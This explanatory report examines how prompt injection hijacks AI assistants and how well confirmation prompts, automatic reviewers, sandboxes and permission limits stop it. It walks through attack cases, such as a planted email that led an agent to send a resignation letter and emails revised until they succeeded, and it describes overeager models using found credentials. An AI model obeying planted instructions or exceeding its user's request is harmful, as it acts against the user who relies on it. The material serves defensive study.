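# How well user confirmation and default safeguards protect AI assistants against prompt injection

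## How prompt injection works and which safeguards stand in its way

Vendors have connected AI assistants to email accounts, browsers, files and command lines so that users can hand over whole tasks. An assistant that works this way (vendors often call this an agent) reads a lot of text that its user did not write and may never look at. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file, email or tool result, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call the injection indirect when a third party plants the text. This form threatens even someone who only asks for help with their inbox.

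### A planted email, step by step

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) includes a demonstration in which a user about to go on holiday asks an assistant to draft an out-of-office reply. OpenAI had trained a model to attack the agent in Atlas, its web browser, to find weaknesses before outsiders did.

In one demonstration, the attack started with an email to the user containing an instruction to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. The email had no effect until the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply and the agent went through the inbox as part of that work. The text of the email then entered the model's context, which is the text from which the model produces its next output, and the model treated the instruction as authoritative. A language model cannot send email on its own, so it writes a request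 for an action, known as a tool call, and the software around it carries out the request. The agent sent the resignation letter to the chief executive and never wrote the out-of-office reply. OpenAI then used the exploit to harden Atlas.

The user may see nothing odd in such an email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. One message carried a malicious attachment for the human and hidden instructions for the assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary could present it as urgent. Attackers often hide the instructions in HTML comments, invisible text, encoded data or zero-width characters. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

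Injected instructions don't have to be hidden, though. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. To anyone skimming it, the email would look like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, with a list of action items. But it mentions in passing that the recipient's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and should submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system.

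### Why the model cannot simply ignore it

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's input to the database in a way that ensures it never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation distinguishes instructions from data. Gupta and Tembey (2026) make the same point about model architecture in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, where they explain that trusted instructions and outside content become one sequence of tokens and pass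 through the same layers.

Developers wrap the user's words in one kind of tag and the contents of an email in another, and they train models to give the user's words more authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers one explanation, based on how models internally represent the source of a text. Models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, and this tends to override the label when the two conflict. A sentence in an email that is phrased like a user's request can therefore acquire some of a user's authority, even though it is labeled as outside content.

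David C concludes that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. The conclusion leaves open how often attacks succeed. Training may lead a model to ignore a great many planted instructions, but no one can guarantee that it will ignore the next one. OpenAI also concedes that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved. Vendors therefore place further safeguards around the model.

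### Where each safeguard acts

The first chance to stop an injection is to screen what the assistant reads. In Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, a detector scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the model. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that suspicious content still reaches the model, but with a warning to return to what the user asked for. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Google's Chrome checks every page its agent opens and blocks actions based on content it classifies as an attack. Such a check might well catch a crude resignation email. The restructuring email is harder to catch because a detector would have to recognise a lie, often without the context that would expose it. For this reason, OpenAI does not rely on input filters alone.

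Once the email is in the context, the next safeguard is the model's training. Vendors train models on known attacks and teach them to rank the user's instructions above anything in a tool result. The user's wording also matters. OpenAI, in *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), advises against requests as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for planted text to mislead the model. Gupta and Tembey count an attack as successful only when the model follows the planted instructions. The attack success rate is the share of injection attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal.

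If the model does propose the letter, an automatic reviewer may stop it. The reviewer is a model that allows or blocks each action in place of the user. The design depends on keeping the attacker's text away from the reviewer. Anthropic gives Claude Code's reviewer the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but strips out the tool results and the first model's explanations, so neither the planted email nor a hijacked model's justifications can reach the reviewer directly. Parker writes that Chrome's reviewer receives only metadata about the proposed action. OpenAI's reviewer for its coding assistant, Codex, assesses requests to act outside the sandbox.

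In the holiday case, the reviewer would compare a request for an out-of-office reply with a resignation letter, and the mismatch would be obvious. It would be less obvious if the user had asked the assistant to deal with everything that came in overnight. Anthropic acknowledges that withholding the tool results from the reviewer also has a drawback. If the assistant acts on a name or number that the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether it came from a legitimate lookup or had no source. An automatic reviewer's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

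An approval prompt, or confirmation dialogue, instead shows the action to the user and waits for them to allow or refuse it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows the prompt for a shell command as a box containing the command, a short description and several options. The user can run the command, run it and stop being asked about commands of that kind, refuse it or, on some prompts, switch to the automatic reviewer. OpenAI often designs its agents to ask before they send an email or complete a purchase. A user who reads the prompt before the letter is sent has a very good chance of noticing that it is addressed to the chief executive.

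The option to stop asking creates an allow rule, which lets a class of actions run without an approval prompt. Claude Code also has ask rules, which always prompt the user, and deny rules, which always block the action. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. The software enforces these rules rather than the model, so no wording in an email can change them. However, an allow rule applies regardless of the reason for an action, so it lets through a hijacked model's command as readily as the user's own.

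Some products require user approval less often. With plan approval, the user approves or rejects a whole plan at once. In a bypass mode, the assistant acts without approval prompts, although Anthropic says Claude Code still prompts the user in a few cases. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments.

A sandbox limits which files and networks an assistant can reach, whatever the assistant decides to do. On a user's own machine, Codex works inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces, typically confined to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A sandbox would do little to stop the resignation letter, because the assistant has permission to use the mail account that sends it. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, covers shell commands but not the assistant's other tools. A sandbox would help a good deal if the email had told the assistant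 to run a command that uploads a folder to a stranger's server. Browsers need a different kind of boundary, and Parker describes one for Chrome that restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. That boundary wouldn't stop the letter either, because the mail site would be one of the relevant sites.

The remaining safeguard is to limit the accounts and data the assistant can access. An assistant that could write drafts but not send them would have left the letter unsent in a folder. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Anyone can send an email, so an assistant that has just read the inbox should not be able to do anything its user wouldn't let a stranger do. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent much of what people want from an email assistant,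 including replying in their name. OpenAI takes a narrower approach and looks for points where outside text could influence the use of a dangerous capability. When ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, a check either blocks the transmission or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation.

### Who sets them

A default is a setting that applies unless the user or an administrator changes it. Administrators run the assistant for an organisation, and in the coding assistants their settings generally override the user's. In Codex, for example, users can write their own policy for the automatic reviewer, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* specifies that an administrator's policy takes precedence. OpenAI requires its own staff to use the Codex sandbox and to have approval before the assistant contacts an unfamiliar domain.

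| Safeguard | Vendor | User | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of what is read | Builds and updates the detector | – | Can strip hidden text from mail before the assistant reads it |
| The model's own resistance | Trains the model | Can keep requests narrow | – |
| Automatic reviewer | Supplies the model and a standard policy | Can turn it on or off and adjust the policy | Can change the policy for everyone, or in Claude Code forbid this mode |
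| Approval prompt | Chooses which actions prompt at first | Answers, adds allow rules, changes mode | Can impose rules and forbid bypass mode |
| Sandbox | Supplies it and its starting limits | Can widen or remove it where permitted | Can require it and restrict network access |
| Limits on accounts and data | Offers controls such as browsing while logged out | Chooses what to connect | Chooses which features staff may use |

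### Four causes of a harmful action

Anthropic distinguishes prompt injection from two other ways an assistant may do damage, neither of which involves hostile text. An overeager model pursues the right goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it found. A model making an honest mistake misjudges the consequences of an action, for instance by deleting a shared resource it misidentified as a test copy. In the holiday case, an overeager assistant might also decline every meeting in the user's calendar, and a mistaken one might send the reply to the whole company. Overreach is the general term for an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, whether or not an attacker caused it.

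The fourth cause is misuse, meaning harm that the assistant's user, or someone in control of the account, deliberately asks for. OpenAI's definition of injection requires a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, so it excludes misuse. The fourth cause on Anthropic's list is instead a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice.

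Which safeguards help depends on the cause. Screening for hostile text does not stop an overeager model, because there is no hostile text to find. The automatic reviewer and the approval prompt judge the action itself, so they can stop overreach from any source, although a user may share the model's mistaken belief that a resource is only a test copy. The approval prompt is useless against misuse because the person answering it wants the action to happen. The automatic reviewer helps only partly. In Claude Code, a user can clear many of the reviewer's blocks by naming the blocked action and exactly what makes it dangerous, though Anthropic does not let users clear some of them. Limits set by an administrator work better because the user cannot lift them.

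### Three questions about protection

How well user confirmation stops harmful actions depends on coverage, the share of harmful actions that trigger an approval prompt, and on the refusal rate, the share of harmful actions that users reject when asked. Users accept most approval prompts, but most proposed actions are harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not by itself show that the refusal rate is low. Approval fatigue, the decline in users' attention as prompts are repeated, is a reason to expect refusals to become rarer with use.

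The attack success rate and the reviewer's miss rate are the relevant measures of whether default safeguards catch the attacks that people miss. Both rates describe a particular product in a particular configuration.

Products also differ in which protections are on by default and in who must configure the rest. A sandbox that administrators can require protects an organisation only if its administrator does so.

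## What an approval prompt can stop in principle

An approval prompt stops a harmful action only when the assistant shows the prompt and the user then refuses. The share of harmful actions that prompts stop is therefore the product of two numbers:

share stopped = coverage × refusal rate

Suppose a coding assistant asks for approval before 60% of the harmful actions it might attempt, and users refuse 17% of those requests. The prompts then stop 0.60 × 0.17 = 10.2% of harmful actions. An administrator could try to raise this figure by making the assistant ask before every action. Coverage rises to 100%, but users see many more prompts and pay less attention to each. If they then refuse only 5% of harmful actions, the prompts stop 5%, about half as many as before.

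The coverage figures are assumptions. The refusal rates come from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

### When asking about everything pays off

Let c be the coverage when the assistant asks about only some actions, and r the refusal rate under that policy, which stops a share c × r of attacks. Asking about every action raises coverage to 100%, so the share stopped equals the refusal rate under the new policy. Asking about everything therefore stops more attacks only if its refusal rate is higher than c × r. In the example, this threshold is 10.2%, which is 40% below r. A drop in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% is about 71%, which exceeds that limit.

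| Policy | Coverage | Refusal rate | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about some actions | 60% | 17% | 10.2% |
| Ask about everything, with fatigue | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Ask about everything, at break-even | 100% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Ask about very few actions | 20% | 17% | 3.4% |

As the last row shows, a product whose prompts cover only a fifth of harmful actions would do better to ask about everything, even with tired users. If users refuse 17% of the harmful actions they are asked about under selective prompting and 5% when asked about everything, the two policies stop the same number of harmful actions when selective prompts cover about 29% of them.

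The example favors selective prompting in one way, because someone who sees fewer prompts an hour still reaches the fiftieth eventually, and the formula leaves out whether attention recovers between sessions. But it also counts every harmful action equally, which can understate the benefit of selective prompting. A vendor that prompts for payments and deletions but not for small edits may prevent more harm than its coverage suggests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argued in a response to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

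Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the same trade-off with 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of them. Turan points out that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, and the fatigue curve isn't based on human data. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, far from the 17% in Anthropic's experiment.

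Coverage also depends on what counts as harmful. In Turan's labels, a language model marked 45 of the 125 actions as safe when playing a cautious reviewer and 87 when playing a pragmatic one.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related question of how often an assistant should check in with the user to catch ordinary errors. It places checks where they would minimise the total time a task takes, including the time to find a mistake and redo the work. In a study with 48 participants, this cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. The method suits correctable work such as a spreadsheet, but it is a poor guide to attacks, where lost time matters much less than the harm, which may be irreversible.

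Some vendors measure something close to coverage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a "confirmation recall" of 91%, the share of test cases requiring confirmation in which the agent asked first. OpenAI considers this an underestimate. For financial transactions the figure was 100%. If prompts covered 91% of harmful actions and users refused 17% of those prompts, only about 15% of harmful actions would be stopped, and the main limit would be users' attention. But the tests concerned the agent's own mistakes, and they counted only actions that OpenAI thought deserved a prompt. OpenAI also trained the model to ask, so an attacker who hijacks the model may be able to stop it from asking. Hijacking the model would not disable an ask rule that separate software enforces.

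### Actions that never reach a prompt

Reading data usually triggers no approval prompt. Anthropic's Claude Code runs a fixed list of read-only tools, including file reads and text searches, without a check. This is sensible, since a prompt for every file would quickly overwhelm the user. But a hijacked assistant can then collect confidential material unnoticed, and a prompt can help only if it appears before the assistant sends that material out.

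An approval prompt also doesn't appear when the harm lies in what the assistant tells its user. OpenAI lists an incorrect answer among the possible results of an injection. For example, an assistant comparing laptops might read a product page with planted text and recommend the attacker's laptop. If the user decides to buy it, a prompt before the purchase would show the correct model and price, and the user would approve it because the recommendation has already persuaded them.

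Material can also leave through a channel the user has already permitted, such as a team chat covered by an allow rule. A single approval can authorise more than the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. The paper's analysis counts uninformative prompts of this kind as a factor in 31 of 290 reports.

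Even where a prompt does appear, its text may itself reflect injected content and make the action look more harmless than it is.

### Why confirmation cannot stop misuse

An approval prompt stops few or no harmful actions when the user intends misuse, because that user wants the actions to happen and will approve them. Requiring approval for more actions doesn't change this. The same is true of an intruder who has taken over an account, because the prompt appears in the intruder's session. Confirmation could help in these cases only if the request went to someone else, such as a colleague who must countersign a payment or the account's real owner on a separate device.

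OpenAI's list of safeguards for ChatGPT agent fits this reasoning. It includes user confirmations as a defense against prompt injection and the agent's mistakes, but not against users who ask for something harmful. For those users, OpenAI relied mainly on training the model to refuse. In its tests, the agent refused 97% of prohibited financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89% of high-stakes ones such as account transfers. OpenAI also lists Watch Mode, which it says pauses the agent on sensitive sites if the user leaves the tab. This probably wouldn't deter people misusing the agent, since they have good reason to stay on the tab.

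### Who should judge an action

Refusal rates this low raise the question of why the user should be the judge. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that only the user knows what the user intended, and that an attacker can manipulate a model acting as judge just as they can manipulate the assistant.

The other side replies that people do not exercise this judgment. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Cat Wu of Anthropic told the software developer Simon Willison that, with the automatic reviewer, the risks of injection and data theft are "far lower than the average human reviewer". Anthropic supplies that reviewer, so it has an interest in the comparison. But its records also show that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code puts to them, so people evidently do exercise judgment over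 some questions.

Wang and colleagues call current human participation "broken" and describe users as "OK-button machines", but they give five reasons why the user should remain the final authority.

The first objection to an automatic reviewer is that it checks each action against what the user asked for, and requests like "fix this bug" are vague. This is a fair point about borderline actions but a weaker one about the worst actions, since no sensible reading of "fix this bug" includes publishing the company's source code. Anthropic aims its reviewer at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, and many of these can be judged without a close reading of the request. The user may not be much better placed to judge an action, either. In the products that Wang and colleagues surveyed, most prompts show a raw command on a single line, and more informative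 displays, such as a view of what will change in a file, appear with less common kinds of approval.

Their next reason is stronger. Some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows, such as whether anyone still needs an old folder of reports. A better model cannot supply information that nobody has given it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting agents ask clarifying questions improved task success by up to 74%, though it did not measure security. The argument supports asking users a question they can answer, such as "Do you still need the 2023 reports?", rather than showing them a deletion command with two buttons. It also covers only what the user knows. Whether a supplier has really changed its bank details does not depend on what the user wants, and the user may be no better able to tell than the model.

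The claim that an attacker can manipulate the judge is also correct, but how much this matters has to be tested. Anthropic withholds tool results from its reviewer for this reason. Wang and colleagues reply that a judge with such narrow inputs will do badly on the open-ended decisions that matter most. In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. That is still too high for the reviewer to be a guarantee. But attackers can manipulate people too, and a judge that sometimes fails may still be better than a person who rarely checks.

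Wang and colleagues also hold that intent a user expresses directly, by writing a rule, configuring a sandbox or approving an action, is more reliable than intent a model infers. The argument works well for a rule that limits the assistant to one project folder, because software can check every file access against it without interpretation, but it works badly for an approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes close to testing the argument directly. Policies that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either of the two alternatives, although only the difference from a human-in-the-loop design held up after statistical correction. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 15 ran automatically, and participants approved the other 133 at prompts produced by their own "ask" rules. An "ask" rule postpones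 the decision until the prompt appears, when the user may be tired or in a hurry.

Finally, they appeal to industry practice. None of the 21 products in their survey, which runs to April 2026, used a model to check actions against the user's intent, and they read this as evidence that human judgment works better. The count is open to dispute even for that month, because *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) described Claude Code's automatic reviewer as a deployed system in early April. Anthropic says that this reviewer checks whether actions align with the user's intent, and in August it became the default on several plans. Even if the count is right, the inference is weak, because vendors may favour approval prompts for being cheap to build or for leaving the responsibility with the user, neither of which would make anyone safer.

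Wang and colleagues reject the objection that better models will soon make human judgment unnecessary. They argue that even a more capable model judging actions would lack some context and could itself be attacked. Of their reasons for keeping human judgment, these two hold up best, and they suggest dividing the work. An automatic reviewer can block actions that almost no user would want, and the assistant can ask only about things that only the user knows. Wang and colleagues propose something similar, in which models filter actions and people make the final decision. Anthropic's design is fairly close to this. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

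### When an attack depends on context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, think that automatic defences face a deeper problem than instructions hidden in data, the usual picture of an injection. They consider an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. Nothing is wrong with the wording, so whether the refund is legitimate depends on whether the head of department did approve it. An assistant that disregards all such statements will delay genuine refunds, and one that believes them will pay fraudulent ones.

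Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe the problem using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, recipient and subject, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may pass. They apply the same list to an assistant's actions. An attacker succeeds by misleading the assistant about one of these items, very often by making it seem that someone has given permission.

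Two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, in which the sender either falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply or said only that an automated reply would be fine. The detectors' AUROCs were 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random email with the false claim than to a random one without it, and guessing gives 0.5.

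These detectors learned to spot typical attack phrases, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian kept such phrases out of both versions. This makes the test hard, and it doesn't measure how well the detectors catch cruder attacks. But better training on wording would not remove the difficulty, because whether a sentence claiming authority is an attack depends on whether the user granted that authority, and a detector can't determine that from the email alone.

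In a further experiment, a second model repeatedly revised emails to make an assistant send a message its user had not authorised. The revised emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals. The attacking model had up to 45 attempts per scenario and knew the assistant's standing instructions, which told the assistant to send email without asking the user when it judged this appropriate. The 96.7% therefore measures how often a persistent attacker could manipulate the model when there was no approval prompt.

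Their theoretical argument starts with two situations that look identical to the assistant. In one, the action is appropriate, and in the other, an attacker has faked the circumstances. Because the assistant can't tell them apart, it must act with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

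The proof does not establish that such a pair of situations exists in every product, so the "always" in the title overstates the theorem. Extra verification can distinguish the two situations, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian list consulting the user as one way to do it. If the assistant follows the user's answer, the sum of the two error rates falls from 1 by the rate at which the user refuses attacks minus the rate at which the user refuses legitimate actions. A user who refuses 17% of attacks and no legitimate actions lowers the sum to 0.83, while a user who approves everything leaves it at 1.

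Clear limits stated in advance worked better in one of their tests. A colleague's email requested a task that the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said beforehand that outside messages needed their sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that stating one's intent helps, at least where a user can foresee the problem and no attacker is trying to persuade the model otherwise.

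Newer models are also harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection in OpenAI's own automated tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. This large improvement matters in practice, but it does not contradict the theorem, which concerns cases where the assistant lacks the information to decide correctly, however well its developers have trained it.

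### Limiting the damage of a successful attack

OpenAI concludes that vendors should design systems to contain an attack that has already fooled the model. It compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie successfully, so the employer gives the worker rules and also uses software to cap refunds and flag suspected phishing emails. OpenAI has reason to plan for failure, since the restructuring email worked half the time in testing when the user had given the assistant a broad request.

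Unlike a prompt, a cap reduces the harm each successful attack does, even if nobody notices the attack. If a cap halved the average damage, prompts that covered 60% of harmful actions would match it only if users refused 83% of the harmful actions they saw, assuming that all harmful actions did equal damage. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it switched off the agent's memory so that no injection could extract data from it, and it restricted the agent's command-line network requests mostly to downloads of images and certain datasets. Users lost some useful features as a result.

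Limits of this kind help least when a single permitted action does all the harm. A cap on the number of emails would not have stopped the resignation letter, and a prompt naming the recipient is still the better safeguard there. OpenAI still uses such prompts in its Safe Url check, which looks for information from a conversation that is about to go to a third party, including through web searches and page visits that would not normally need approval. OpenAI says the check rarely triggers. When it does, it either blocks the transmission or shows the user exactly what would be sent, so users get few prompts.

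## What earlier warnings and defaults taught about user attention

Long before people had to approve AI assistants' actions, they had to decide whether to continue past browser warnings about suspicious websites and whether to let phone apps read their messages. Researchers have recorded millions of these decisions. People heeded some of the warnings far more often than the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused dangerous commands.

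### Browser warnings in the laboratory and in the field

Wang and colleagues want users to keep the final say over an assistant's actions. They support their case with the often repeated claim that people click through more than 90% of certificate warnings without reading them. A browser shows these warnings when it cannot verify a website's identity, sometimes because someone is intercepting the connection but more often because the site's owner has made a configuration mistake. The study Wang and colleagues cite for the figure is about security analysts and the alarms they handle at work, not about browser users.

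In a 2009 laboratory experiment described in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), 90% of participants clicked through the warning on their bank's site in Firefox 2 and in Internet Explorer 7. In Firefox 3, which had a different warning, 55% did. When other researchers repeated the experiment, 80% clicked through in Firefox 3.5 and 72% in Internet Explorer 7. But more than 40% of the participants in the repeat experiment said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task.

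Akhawe and Felt counted 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013 to find out what people do on their own computers. The data came from people who had agreed to share usage statistics. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

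The 90% claim is therefore wrong for both browsers, and badly wrong for Firefox. Chrome's certificate figure is based on 16.7 million warnings. Firefox's is much less certain because it is based on about 11,000, all shown to people running test versions of the browser.

The malware and phishing figures are more useful than the certificate figures for judging approval prompts. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list of dangerous sites that had very few false alarms, so almost everyone who clicked through was making a mistake. People turned back at between 77% and 93% of these warnings. The certificate figures don't give a comparable refusal rate because the browsers could not distinguish attacks from harmless cases, such as a colleague's badly configured test site, where clicking through is the right decision.

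### What made one warning work better than another

Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users, although the danger was the same. Part of the gap came from which warnings were counted. Firefox by default remembered a decision to proceed, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who heeds the warning on one site but visits another nine times despite its warning, which gives a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites, such as PayPal, outright when their certificates failed, so its figures left out warnings that people would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

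The warning itself explained much of the remaining difference between Chrome and Firefox. When Google briefly showed Chrome users a version of the Firefox warning, the share of warnings they heeded rose to 44%. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tried to write a warning that people would understand by removing the technical terms and cutting the text to a sentence. In surveys with 7,537 responses, understanding was still low, both for their text and for the text of four existing browsers.

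They also changed the warning's appearance. A bright blue button took the user back to safety, and the option to proceed was a gray link that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". According to Felt's slides, users heeded 30.9% of warnings with the old design and 58.3% with the new one, in samples of about 4,600 each. A third version reached only 32.1%, and Felt concluded that this kind of design "works where text fails". After Google released the new warning in Chrome 37, the share heeded rose from 37% to 62%. Three years later, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) still listed poor understanding as an open problem in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*.

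Browser warnings that recommended a choice made millions of people safer without teaching them what the warnings meant. This approach depends on designers knowing which choice to recommend. Turning back from a web page rarely does much harm, so a browser can steer everyone towards it.

Akhawe and Felt also saw signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings for the most common certificate error, half of the time within about 1.7 seconds. For the less common expired-certificate warnings, they clicked through 57.4%, half of the time within 2.7 seconds. Repetition may not fully explain the difference, because expired certificates tend to appear on sites that used to work and so may be more surprising.

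Technical skill did not seem to help. Akhawe and Felt treated Linux use as a rough sign of skill. Firefox users on Linux clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The pattern did not hold for every warning, but it is a reason not to assume that programmers will read a coding assistant's prompts more carefully than other people.

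### Phone permissions that few people read

An approval prompt is more like a phone permission request than a malware warning, because it asks the user to allow something that is usually legitimate. In 2011, Android showed a list of permissions after the user pressed "Download" and before it installed the app. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online for *Android Permissions* (2012). They also interviewed 25 other users and watched them install apps on their own phones.

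About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. In the laboratory group, 42% did not know the permissions list existed. Another 42%, or ten people, knew about it but did not look, and three of those ten said they used to. About 90% of apps asked for at least one permission, so the list did little to help people identify unusual apps.

Paying attention to the warnings would not have been enough, because people often misunderstood them. Only 8 of 302 people correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. For a permission to place phone calls, 35% chose the right answer and 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card. Felt and colleagues suspect that the large heading above it, "Services that cost you money", misled them. However, an answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of all answers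 were at least partly right.

A minority did use the permissions list, and one in five laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Others learned about permissions from user reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants consulted. Felt and colleagues suggest that attentive users could protect the rest through such reviews. That works for an app that millions of people install in the same form, but much less well for a command an assistant composes for one person's task.

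### How attention fades and partly returns

Habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, is the best-documented mechanism behind approval fatigue. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, an early brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a large drop in visual processing the second time people saw a warning, and further drops after that. The brain compares what it sees with a stored impression and does less processing if the two match.

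That study covered a single session, but in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed in with ordinary software screens. Their brain activity and the number of points where their eyes rested both fell within each day and over the week. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. A fresh session therefore restores some of a user's attention to approval prompts, but probably not all.

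Having 15 people view 260 images a day in a scanner is very different from ordinary computer use, and reduced attention need not lead to worse decisions. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 102 students over three weeks. Every weekday, the students downloaded and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording audio at any time. The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, and about a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission.

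At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those who saw a warning with changing colors, symbols and animations rejected 76%. Later researchers have tried similar changes to the prompts that AI assistants show users.

Students who installed a risky app suffered no harm, so some may have concluded that the warnings didn't signal real danger. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that the group with changing warnings also suffered no harm, and its performance declined much less. Novelty therefore mattered, even if other factors did too.

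The decline is serious, but 55% is much higher than the refusal rates in Anthropic's experiment. The students saw about 71 warnings each, while Anthropic's testers refused only 5% of dangerous commands after 50. But the students saw theirs over 15 days, with nights and weekends in between, and had passed a quiz on what to reject. Part of the difference is probably that the students knew what to look for, which few people do when a shell command appears.

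### Training people to be careful

An organization that cannot rely on its staff's attention may try to improve it through training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested such training in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), a randomized trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. They ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Employees who clicked a link in one of the emails saw training material or, in the control group, an error page.

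Trained employees' failure rate was only about 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most people spent less than a minute on the training page, so the trial measures the effect of training as employers deliver it more than what an attentive student could learn. Those who finished an interactive version did better later, but people who choose to finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with.

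The email's content made a far larger difference. Under 2% of recipients clicked a link to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked one about a change to the vacation policy. An attacker can pick the more effective lure, and so can someone who writes a prompt injection. An employer that trains its staff to inspect approval prompts should expect a small benefit at most, unless the training is much more engaging than usual.

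### Changing the default instead

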